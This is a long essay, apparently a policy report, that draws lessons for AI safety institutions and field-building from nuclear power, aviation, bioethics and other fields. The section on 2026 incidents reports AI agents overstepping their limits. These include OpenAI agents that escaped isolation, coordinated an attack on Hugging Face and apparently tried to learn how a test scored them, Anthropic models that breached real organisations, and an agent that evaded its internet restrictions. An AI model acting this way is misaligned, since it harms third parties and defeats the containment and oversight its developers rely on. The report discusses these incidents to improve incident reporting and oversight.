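He found many near misses, including some that safety measures had caused. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar station in Greenland. The air force had sent the bomber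 to check that the Soviet Union hadn't destroyed the station, but if one of the bombs had exploded, commanders might have concluded that the Soviets had destroyed it.

Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Officers often hid or played down mistakes to protect themselves and their units, so the military learnt less than high-reliability theory would predict. Defenders of that theory can fairly reply that somebody stopped each incident before it became a disaster, and that they studied unusually good organisations and didn't claim that every military command was one. The records therefore don't prove that accidents are inevitable, but they are strong evidence that a long run without disaster may be due to luck and doesn't show that an organisation is learning.

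AI agents are becoming more like Perrow's difficult cases. Developers run many of them at once, and the agents can affect one another in unexpected ways and act faster than people can follow. But developers can change both features more easily than nuclear engineers can, by limiting which agents communicate, making them wait for approval before certain actions, and running fewer at a time. Developers should probably do this before they add another layer of monitoring.

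### Chernobyl and safety culture

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, during a test of its emergency power supply. The operators had switched off some safety systems and let the reactor fall into an unstable state. When they tried to shut it down, the tips of the control rods briefly increased the reaction instead of stopping it. Engineers had noticed this flaw at a plant in Lithuania in 1983 but, as with Davis-Besse, the lesson had not reached the people who most needed it, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know how serious the flaw was.

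An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident. The term refers to the shared habits and priorities that shape how an organisation treats safety in its daily work. The group at first mainly blamed the operators, but in 1992, with more information, it gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. The term is less helpful when managers use it to criticise workers' attitudes without fixing a dangerous design.

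According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a good safety culture as a "collective commitment by leaders and individuals to emphasize safety over competing goals". The industry's own definition makes safety the "overriding priority". Almost any company could claim to meet either definition, so outsiders need more concrete evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, looks at whether workers can report problems without punishment. It says workers could not do so at the Millstone plant in Connecticut and the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and that severe safety problems followed at both. An evaluator could ask an AI company when an employee last stopped a test or delayed a release, and what happened to that person's career afterwards.

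### Leveson's systems approach

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who helped investigate the Therac-25 overdoses, thinks many people confuse safety with reliability. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, its legs shook when they unfolded, and its software registered the shaking as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software probably did what their designers had specified, so more reliable parts would not have saved it.

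In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a government agency, acts on a process and receives information about the result. To act correctly, it needs an accurate picture of the process. The operators at Three Mile Island had a wrong picture because the indicator light showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. In Leveson's method, analysts start with the harms people want to prevent and identify who or what controls the process. They then ask how each action could cause harm if a controller fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too early or too late.

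Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies these ideas to AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts reviewed the evidence. He argues that a model can't be safe or unsafe by itself, because harm also depends on the software around it, the people who use it and the organisation that runs it. He praises the experts for mentioning system safety but thinks they focused too much on technical fixes, many of which developers add only after they have built the model.

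Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) are more optimistic about the research. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, they review 383 papers and argue that AI safety is a natural extension of older engineering practice. But the largest group of papers in their review concerned noisy or unusual data, which is mostly a reliability problem. AI researchers have therefore continued the part of the older tradition that Leveson considers insufficient. The review covers papers found up to November 2023 and leaves out most work outside academic journals, so it may understate more recent research on containing and monitoring agents.

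Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, since nobody can list the hazards of a system that people may use for anything. This is a good objection to certifying a model as safe for every purpose, but a much weaker one to a safety case for one company's use of a model in one setting, where people can say what the model controls and who can stop it.

### The incidents of 2026

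In 2026 AI developers had their own failures to learn from. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. In late August, OpenAI and two outside organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood, published reports on the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

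Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest test was in April. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. That month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, and another of its agents got around limits on its internet access, which led to the broadest training pause that year.

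The people running these tests had a problem similar to the one operators faced at Three Mile Island. They believed the test environment was closed because they had set it up that way, but it wasn't. An independent check, during the test, of whether anything is leaving the environment would serve the same purpose as a light connected directly to the valve.

The companies did better than Babcock & Wilcox in that three detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack appeared within about six weeks, two of them by outsiders. But an earlier warning might have helped other developers. If someone at Anthropic had noticed the problem in April and told other companies, OpenAI would have had about three months to check its own tests. Publication alone also did not prevent another failure. An OpenAI agent escaped its limits less than a month after the reports came out.

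The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an inquiry into several AI companies on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A senator had already opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Such investigations can force a company to hand over evidence, but they can also make its lawyers reluctant to share anything voluntarily. Aviation deals with this reluctance by having the National Transportation Safety Board investigate the causes of accidents and leave punishment to others. American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

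### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let embedded evaluators inside their companies. These evaluators would be less like INPO's inspectors than like the NRC's resident inspectors, who have offices at nuclear plants and can walk in on any shift. The NRC limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant so that they don't become too friendly with its staff. AI companies could easily copy this rule, but they can't copy the legal powers behind a resident inspector, whose findings can lead to a fine or a shutdown. An invited evaluator can only try to persuade the company, unless the agreement allows the evaluator to publish or to inform a government.

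Embedding evaluators also wouldn't be enough to spread lessons between companies. INPO's inspectors take what they learn at one plant back to their own plants, but an AI evaluator might have to sign an agreement that forbids this.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

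Voluntary schemes without a strong regulator have a poor record. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, found that American companies in the programme improved their environmental performance no faster than companies outside it, and possibly more slowly. They suggested that the programme had attracted poor performers that wanted a good reputation without the effort of improving.

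The accord could still become useful. An auditor who measures several companies against the same standard could do some of what INPO does, and the board committees would give the results to people who can replace a chief executive. But INPO's members knew that the NRC could close their plants, and American AI companies have no comparable reason to fear a bad audit.

### A race, and a product that keeps changing

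| Condition | Nuclear power after 1979 | Airlines | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared consequences | One accident threatened every company | A crash can frighten passengers away from other airlines | Uncertain: a rival's accident may bring new rules or new customers |
| Regulator in the background | Can close a plant | Can ground an aircraft | No American agency licenses frontier models |
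| Competition | Most companies had local monopolies | Strong | Very strong |
| Life of the product | Decades | Decades | Months |

Companies can share safety lessons even when they compete. Airlines compete for passengers and still report near misses. Many American power companies lost their monopolies after the 1990s but stayed in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose rules forbid members to use its information for competitive advantage. Sharing is harder when a safety lesson contains a trade secret. The head of the American agency for offshore drilling raised this objection to creating a similar organization for the oil industry. An AI company would face the same problem if explaining why its model misbehaved meant revealing its training methods. Companies could begin by sharing how they isolate and monitor models, which reveals less about how they train them.

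A more serious problem is that AI companies are racing each other. In 1979 a power company that closed a reactor for three months to investigate a fault lost money but kept its customers, whereas an AI company that stops for three months may lose its lead. This makes its managers more likely to treat an incident as minor. The race also makes it less certain that one company's disaster would hurt the others. AI companies are hostages of each other, in the way Rees described, if the public would blame AI in general for a disaster, but not if customers would move to a rival.

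Some lessons stop being useful when models change. INPO could inspect a plant every two years because the same pumps and valves would still be there. An AI company may replace its best model several times in that period, and a lesson about one model's behaviour may not apply to the next. Lessons about test environments, access rights and who must approve an experiment should last longer. Since 2014, according to the NRC's report, INPO has also monitored data from all its members' plants between inspections, and it gives more attention to plants that show signs of decline. AI companies would need to rely on this kind of monitoring even more.

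### Setting up a system for AI

A confidential reporting system is the easiest first step. Employees at any AI developer could report near misses to a neutral organisation, which would remove identifying details and warn other developers. The organisation would need staff who understand the technology, and promises from employers and regulators not to punish honest reports. It should have no regulatory power over developers, just as NASA had none over the pilots who reported to it. The system is failing if it receives only trivial reports, or if the same kind of incident keeps happening after a warning.

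In a 2025 study that Hatz reviews, Ortega advises developers to decide what counts as a near miss before any incident occurs. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", but most of its categories apply only when someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has occurred. The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse would not have met that standard. A better rule would cover any case in which a model accessed a system it was not supposed to, whether or not it did damage.

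Peer evaluation would find problems that nobody reports. Engineers from rival companies know where to look, and they would bring good ideas back to their own companies. Peer evaluation works best with a common standard, grades that chief executives have to defend to one another, and some penalty for ignoring those grades, perhaps through insurers or large customers. The industry's lobbying group shouldn't run it, as the Deepwater Horizon commission warned about oil rig inspections. Outsiders should be suspicious if every company receives a high grade, or if a company loses nothing by leaving the scheme.

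A permanent investigation board takes longer to create because it needs a law, but it could obtain records that companies would rather withhold. It suits the few incidents serious enough to justify a public account, and it should publish its findings even when nobody was hurt. The board is working poorly if it only recommends replacing one faulty control, or if companies don't have to say publicly which recommendations they reject.

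Governments would still need to do their own inspections of companies. Peer evaluators and near-miss reports can help a regulator decide what to inspect, but Peach Bottom's managers had two years of criticism from other companies and changed little until the NRC shut the plant.

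## Growing a field

Regulators, peer inspectors and embedded evaluators all need to understand AI models well, and few people do. Donors and governments can pay to train more people. But money draws people towards whatever work is fashionable, and researchers may hesitate to criticise the organisations that pay them. A funder has to decide whom to support, where those people should work and how much public attention to seek.

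### Muehlhauser's two findings

To find precedents for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser went through its earlier work on the history of giving, skimmed the case studies in *The Almanac of American Philanthropy* and asked colleagues for suggestions. He read or skimmed more than fifty books. He favoured fields that looked like AI risk research in 2016.

He concluded that funders have already tried most of the obvious ways to build up an academic field, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these often work. He also concluded that fields differ enormously in who funds them, how closely donors direct the work, and how much of the growth comes from deliberate effort rather than outside events.

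The second conclusion limits the first, because a fellowship programme that succeeded in one field may have depended on a scandal or an election that no donor could have arranged. Muehlhauser's "often" also can't be read as a success rate, since he didn't count the attempts that failed, and histories of philanthropy tend to cover the gifts that donors are proud of. He is right to be cautious about his own accounts, since he spent fewer than ten hours on one of his main cases.

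### The gap that doctors left

Until the 1960s, American doctors settled questions of medical ethics among themselves, mostly by asking what was best for the patient. Then heart transplants raised new questions, as did scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Most doctors saw such questions as a distraction from medicine, but philosophers and theologians began to study them full time and called themselves bioethicists.

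Muehlhauser relies heavily on the historian Robert Baker, who thinks American doctors left a "vacuum of moral authority". From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association let each doctor interpret its ethical principles. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their professional bodies kept control of the ethical questions. The Dutch medical association negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities, and Britain's health service quietly limited dialysis to younger patients. Bioethicists had little say in either decision. Baker's comparison suggests that the vacuum mattered at least as much to the growth of American bioethics as the donors' money.

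Donors paid for people to work in the new field of bioethics. In 1969 Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, with help from the Rockefeller Foundation. It hired researchers, invited visiting scholars and started what became the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute at Georgetown University in 1971, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. One of its scholars, Tom Beauchamp, was the main author of the Belmont Report, an official statement of principles for research on people, and co-wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which became the standard textbook.

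Muehlhauser puts the early funding at $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. A 1972 survey of 102 American medical schools got 94 replies, and none of those schools required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Doctors had not written a textbook, so the schools used Beauchamp's. Hospitals changed even faster. In a 1983 survey, 4.3% of hospitals had an ethics committee, but 60% had one by 1985, after a presidential commission recommended them.

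Patients and research subjects gained advocates for their right to decide what happened to them, and hospital staff gained somewhere to go for help with distressing decisions. Many doctors resented the bioethicists. They thought people without medical training couldn't judge medical dilemmas, and they disliked the bioethicists' caution about new treatments and their preference for religious or rule-based arguments over weighing consequences. People still dispute whether the change was good overall. Bioethicists now hold more varied views than the founders did, but the early laws and court decisions still have a large influence. A donor who helps a young field win quickly may therefore make its first opinions permanent, including the mistaken ones.

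AI safety had a similar gap to fill in 2016, when most computer scientists paid little attention to catastrophic risk. That gap has partly closed, as AI companies now employ safety researchers and write their own safety rules. This makes them more like the European medical associations that kept control of medical ethics. Outsiders probably have the best chance of becoming authorities on questions that a company would rather not investigate, such as whether its safety claims are true.

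### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Neither cryonics nor molecular nanotechnology has grown much as a field. Cryonicists freeze people who have just died, hoping doctors will one day revive them, but cryonics companies had frozen only about 250 people by 2015. Supporters of molecular nanotechnology want to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler popularised in *Engines of Creation* (1986). When President George W. Bush signed a law to fund nanotechnology research in 2003, the money went mainly to chemistry and materials science, and officials largely left Drexler out.

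Muehlhauser noticed that the two groups made the same mistakes. Both sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and both spoke dismissively of the scientists closest to them. Cryobiologists, who study living things at low temperatures, and chemists resented that unproven ideas got more attention than their own research. Some also wrongly assumed that the publicity had brought in a lot of money.

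These scientists then excluded the newcomers. According to a cryonicist's history, which may be biased, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining, threatened to boycott the only firm that sold suitable storage vessels, and urged California's funeral regulator to investigate.

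But perhaps scientists rejected cryonics and molecular nanotechnology because the fields' central claims were doubtful. Nobody has revived a frozen person. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that a machine for building things atom by atom would have "fingers" too fat and too sticky to put single atoms in place. Drexler replied that his designs didn't need such fingers, and that living cells already build complicated molecules. Chemists who agreed with Smalley would have had little reason to fund Drexler's work, no matter how politely he treated them.

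Muehlhauser accepts that this could fully explain the slow growth, and the timing gives it some support. Drexler published a long technical book, *Nanosystems*, in 1992. If the main problem had been a lack of technical work, the book should have helped, but most chemists were still unconvinced eleven years later. It is also possible that they had made up their minds in the 1980s and never read it.

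Environmentalism is a contrary case. Rachel Carson wrote *Silent Spring* (1962) for the general public, and it infuriated the chemical industry, yet the movement grew rapidly. Carson could draw on other scientists' existing research on pesticides.

AI safety itself took its ideas to the public early and survived. Its early recruits included readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, and until quite recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe", as the AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. It has since become one of the most popular topics in computer science departments, as AI models improved enough that the worries seemed more plausible and researchers could test some of them. Doing technical work first and respecting neighbouring fields is still good advice, because it has little downside, but the evidence behind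 a field's claims probably matters more.

### Henry Manne's seminars

The American law professor Henry Manne promoted law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to work out the effects of legal rules. He won over legal experts by teaching them economics. He raised money for seminars, some lasting several weeks, first for law professors and later for federal judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas. He also ran a fellowship for economics students who wanted a law degree, and 16 of its 33 fellows became academics.

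Muehlhauser takes this account from the political scientist Steven Teles, who thinks judges and professors came because the seminars were intellectually exciting. They also made useful contacts there, which Teles calls a by-product. The field also had plenty of easy problems. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago's law school, compared the work to "knocking over Coke bottles with a baseball bat", and joked that he got tenure for telling bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

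The attendance figure shows only that judges came. In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), the economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu compared judges' decisions before and after they attended. Afterwards the judges used more economic language and ruled against regulatory agencies more often. These changes are much stronger evidence that the teaching affected their decisions.

Law and economics spread through law schools after the most prestigious ones adopted it. The Olin Foundation, a conservative funder, paid for programmes at Chicago, Yale and Harvard, and other schools then wanted their own. Olin and similar foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field between 1985 and 1989, a small sum for such a large effect.

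AI safety researchers could run courses like Manne's for security engineers, insurers or judges, who would come if they learnt something useful for their own jobs. However, Manne taught a mature discipline with agreed methods, while alignment is still pre-paradigmatic. A course should therefore present its methods as experiments that may not work, and concentrate on questions with clearer answers, such as how to isolate a model during a test.

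Other conservative lawyers were less successful at first. They set up law firms to argue cases in the public interest, but organised them by region and relied on local businesses for support. Those businesses dropped their free-market principles whenever a government favour would help their profits. Michael Horowitz described these failings bluntly in a 1980 report for the Scaife Foundation. Donors moved their money to new organisations that depended less on business, and two of these later won important cases in the Supreme Court. Teles concludes that successful donors make many different bets, listen to criticism and change course.

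### Neoliberalism and its rich backers

Neoliberals favour free trade, private ownership and limited government. In 1938 they were 26 thinkers with unfashionable ideas. The economist Friedrich Hayek persuaded supporters to spend decades cultivating academics and journalists, and to put off short-term political aims. When prices and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, many people lost faith in the dominant economic theory, and the neoliberals had an alternative ready. By 1980 Margaret Thatcher was in power in Britain, and Ronald Reagan was about to take office in the United States.

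Muehlhauser thinks the neoliberals may have succeeded mainly because their policies benefited large companies and rich people, who could easily afford to promote them. Luck also played a large part. An AI safety funder who copied this plan, by developing policies now and waiting for a crisis to make governments receptive, might not have the same success.

AI safety has rich backers, but only some of its research serves their interests. Research that makes models follow instructions also makes them easier to sell, whereas research that supports limits on training could cost developers a lot of money. If developers and their investors provide most of the funding, the first kind of research will probably grow faster, even if the second would prevent more harm.

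Environmentalists managed without this advantage. Their demands often cost businesses money, and the benefits were spread thinly over millions of people. Even so, the share of Americans who named pollution as a problem needing more government attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. Individuals and small donors paid for most of the largest groups' work, although foundations helped start many organisations.

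Environmentalism shows that a cause can grow without suiting the rich, but its example is hard to follow. Muehlhauser considers much of its success almost accidental. The movement's most useful legal tool was a law requiring government agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, yet the leading environmental groups had almost nothing to do with passing it. People could also see and smell pollution, while the public can't see many of the failures of AI models.

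### Norbert Wiener's warning

A good argument in a prominent place can also fail to start a field. In May 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science*. He cited a draughts program that had learnt to beat its creator, Arthur Samuel of IBM. He argued that learning machines can outdo their designers and may act too fast for anyone to stop them, so people had to be sure that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes his prediction that more capable machines would bring the "catastrophe" of machine dominance "nearer and nearer".

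Samuel's reply appeared in the same journal that September, with the word "refutation" in its title. He wrote that a machine has no will of its own, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it malfunctions. Samuel was right about his draughts program, but he answered only the fear that machines would rebel. Wiener worried mainly that a machine would do exactly what people told it to do when they had told it the wrong thing, and Samuel's reply doesn't remove that danger.

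Nobody set up a research programme to pursue the question. Wiener did not found an institute or train a group of students to continue the work, and he died in 1964. By contrast, scientists who worried about nuclear war had been meeting regularly since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences. Since the 1940s, Wiener had also refused to work for the military, which paid for much of the early research on computers.

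A generous donor in 1960 might not have achieved much either, because computers were too weak to test the idea. But a few university posts could have kept some researchers working on the question. Instead, organised work on it began some forty years later, when Yudkowsky founded MIRI.

### Who pays for AI safety

Today's field has money, but most of it comes from a few sources. These are some of the largest funders in a table of AI safety funders published by Manifund, a non-profit that itself makes small grants.

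| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 70% of the money in the full table for 2025 and expects to give just over half in 2026, though both shares are approximate. Another edition of the table, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, projects $350 million from Longview in 2026 and notes that some money may be counted twice because funders also give to each other. Even accounting for inflation, Coefficient gave more in 2025 than the early donors gave to bioethics in over a decade.

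Relying on one donor is dangerous, as the field learned in 2022. The cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried had promised large sums through his Future Fund, but his company, FTX, went bankrupt and the fund dissolved within a year of opening.

Coefficient's money comes mostly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, their foundation gave OpenAI's non-profit $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic shares, worth about $500 million that November, into a non-profit vehicle. They can no longer profit from the shares personally, but they will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

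People also move between funders and developers. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a team that studied the importance of AI risk and joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. Such moves bring safety expertise into the companies, but they also make it harder to find a grant-maker who has no friends at a developer.

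The sums may soon be much larger. Anthropic went public in 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, a pledge worth $112 billion at that price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects Anthropic's and OpenAI's share sales to create the world's largest charities. Only part of this money will go to AI safety, since the donors also care about causes such as global health. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

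TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on how highly investors value AI companies. One of its examples is Redwood, which receives money from Coefficient and investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Nothing suggests that this funding affected Redwood's findings. Over time, though, a safety institute, like the conservative law firms that relied on local businesses, may find that its supporters stop agreeing with it once its advice becomes expensive for them.

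Having several funders helps if their finances don't all depend on the same things. The research institute FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its supporters included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. That is safer than having one donor, but a fall in the value of AI companies could hurt more than one of these funders at once.

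### A close community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) studies how the field recruits people and produces knowledge. It looks at online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions, and argues that these reinforce one another. A student might discover the subject on a forum, choose a career on its members' advice, and then write papers that other members discuss there. Most of the community's founding ideas came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available.

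Every scientific field has social networks, and people can learn true things from their friends. The study's account of how ideas about AI risk spread therefore doesn't show that those ideas are wrong. The study does show why agreement within the community is weaker evidence than it looks, since many members learnt from the same sources. Some of what it reported has also changed. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now identify only with AI safety.

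Transformer, which receives most of its funding from Coefficient, criticises the community on similar grounds. Many researchers share offices, friends and sometimes homes in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. They often publish on forums and in preprints because peer review is slow and, in computer science, often poor. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine learning conferences, some answered that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

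This can lead to mistakes that an outsider would have noticed. Researchers who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability (the study of how models work inside) keep reinventing their methods. Critics quoted by Transformer compare research on scheming AI models to the ape language experiments of the 1970s, when psychologists who hoped chimpanzees could use language read too much into the animals' signs. The comparison is a fair warning about how to interpret a model's behaviour, though it doesn't show that models can't scheme.

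In July 2026 Navaie proposed eight principles to make the field's research easier to check. They include releasing code and data, reporting failed experiments and conflicts of interest, matching claims to the evidence, and recording what remains uncertain. Navaie wants at least one independent team to try hard to disprove each major safety claim. Researchers could withhold dangerous details if they explained what they had left out and why.

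Readers can score a paper from 0 to 2 on each principle. In a trial on eight papers, the scorers' agreement was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. So people can apply the principles consistently, but nobody has yet tested whether papers that follow them are more reliable. A laboratory that adopted the principles on its own would publish more slowly than its rivals. A large funder could remove this disadvantage by requiring everyone it supports to follow them and paying for the extra work.

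### The split with AI ethics

The field closest to AI alignment is AI ethics, whose researchers mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans. Some of them think talk of future catastrophe takes money and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Some safety researchers answer that calls for justice are too vague for engineers to act on.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 relevant papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations were within one group, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two groups.

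Their figures also show that 51% of authors with at least two of the papers had used keywords from both lists. A shared keyword doesn't prove a shared interest, but the overlap is clearly larger than the headline result suggests. The conference sample also excludes the forums and preprints where many safety researchers publish.

The complaint that AI safety distracts from AI ethics is strongest where the two fields compete for something scarce, such as a legislator's time. It is weaker for private donations, since many AI safety donors give out of fear of catastrophe and might not have funded ethics research instead. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines a simple definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as AI safety. Under that definition, most AI ethics research would already belong to the field. Funders could leave the definition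 unsettled and begin with work that both fields need, such as independent tests of AI systems that companies have already released.

### Decisions for funders

A funder can support many newcomers or concentrate on a few promising ones. Applications to MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme now rejects almost as large a share of applicants as Harvard does. Being selective makes sense when each place takes up an experienced mentor's time. But when nobody knows which methods will succeed, judges may choose people who think like them.

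Introductory courses and small grants can therefore be open to many people, with stricter selection for places that need close supervision. Organisers should tell beginners how few jobs there are. In *Is EA's AI safety work leaving impact on the table?*, a newcomer complains of being good enough to volunteer for well-funded teams but not to join them. One such complaint may only reflect strong competition. The problem is more serious if most grants go to people the grant-makers already know, or if graduates keep taking more courses because they can't find work.

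Universities offer training, independence and public trust, and they can change what a whole profession learns, as bioethics did. The Hartford Foundation, which spent decades building up American geriatrics, helped get questions about older patients into medical licensing exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject. But universities move slowly and can't afford to train frontier models. Independent institutes such as Redwood work faster but depend on a few donors. Developers have the best access to models, but a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that lawyers and communications staff searched papers for anything unflattering.

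The field needs people at AI developers, universities and independent institutes, but donors should give priority to those outside the developers, because developers can pay for their own staff. That means buying computing time and model access for universities, and giving institutes grants long enough to keep them running after an unpopular finding. Donors should investigate when independent researchers stop publishing results that embarrass developers, or when only an institute's close associates cite its work.

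The field can no longer keep quiet until its research matures, because the public already knows that some experts fear AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that activists raised the alarm before building a broad coalition to turn people's fear into political action. Individual researchers can still choose when to publicize each new result, and unless people are in immediate danger, they should let critics try to repeat an alarming experiment before taking it to journalists. Cryonicists and nanotechnologists had publicity long before they had convincing results, and a safety group risks the same reputation if it regularly tells reporters about its findings before other scientists can examine them.

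Donors also need critics. The conservative foundations changed course after reading Horowitz's report, even though it condemned much of the work they had funded. An AI safety funder could commission a similar review every few years from someone who doesn't want a grant, publish it, and say which programmes it will close as a result.

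## Advising governments: the atomic scientists' record

Training more experts doesn't make governments listen to them. Someone who thinks a technology is dangerous can advise officials in private, campaign in public, or join the people building it and try to influence them. Physicists tried all three in the 1940s, with mixed results. Many of them had helped build the atomic bomb because they thought Germany was building one.

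### The German bomb that never was

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard had largely drafted, warning that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany might be working on them. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) recounts that a friend of Roosevelt's delivered the letter that autumn and that the president set up a committee. The committee approved $6,000 for research and took months to pay it out. An army officer on the committee told Szilard that morale, not weapons, won wars.

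The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Germany had excellent physicists and control of the Czech uranium mines. But in June 1942 Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany would need at least two years just to develop the large machines for separating uranium. According to HistoryNet, Speer then gave up on a major weapons programme. German physicists continued small-scale research. When an American intelligence unit searched their laboratories near the end of the war, it found no sign that they had begun to develop a bomb.

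Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, learnt in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter and resigned. Daniel Ellsberg writes in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to stop him explaining why. No other scientist left the project for this reason, although others could have learnt what he knew, and work on the bomb continued after Germany surrendered. Rotblat later recalled that some colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

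### The missile gap

Ellsberg also took part in an imaginary race. He joined RAND in the late 1950s, when American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles within a few years. Many analysts thought these could destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to strike back. Politicians called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap". Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and didn't join RAND's generous pension scheme, because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

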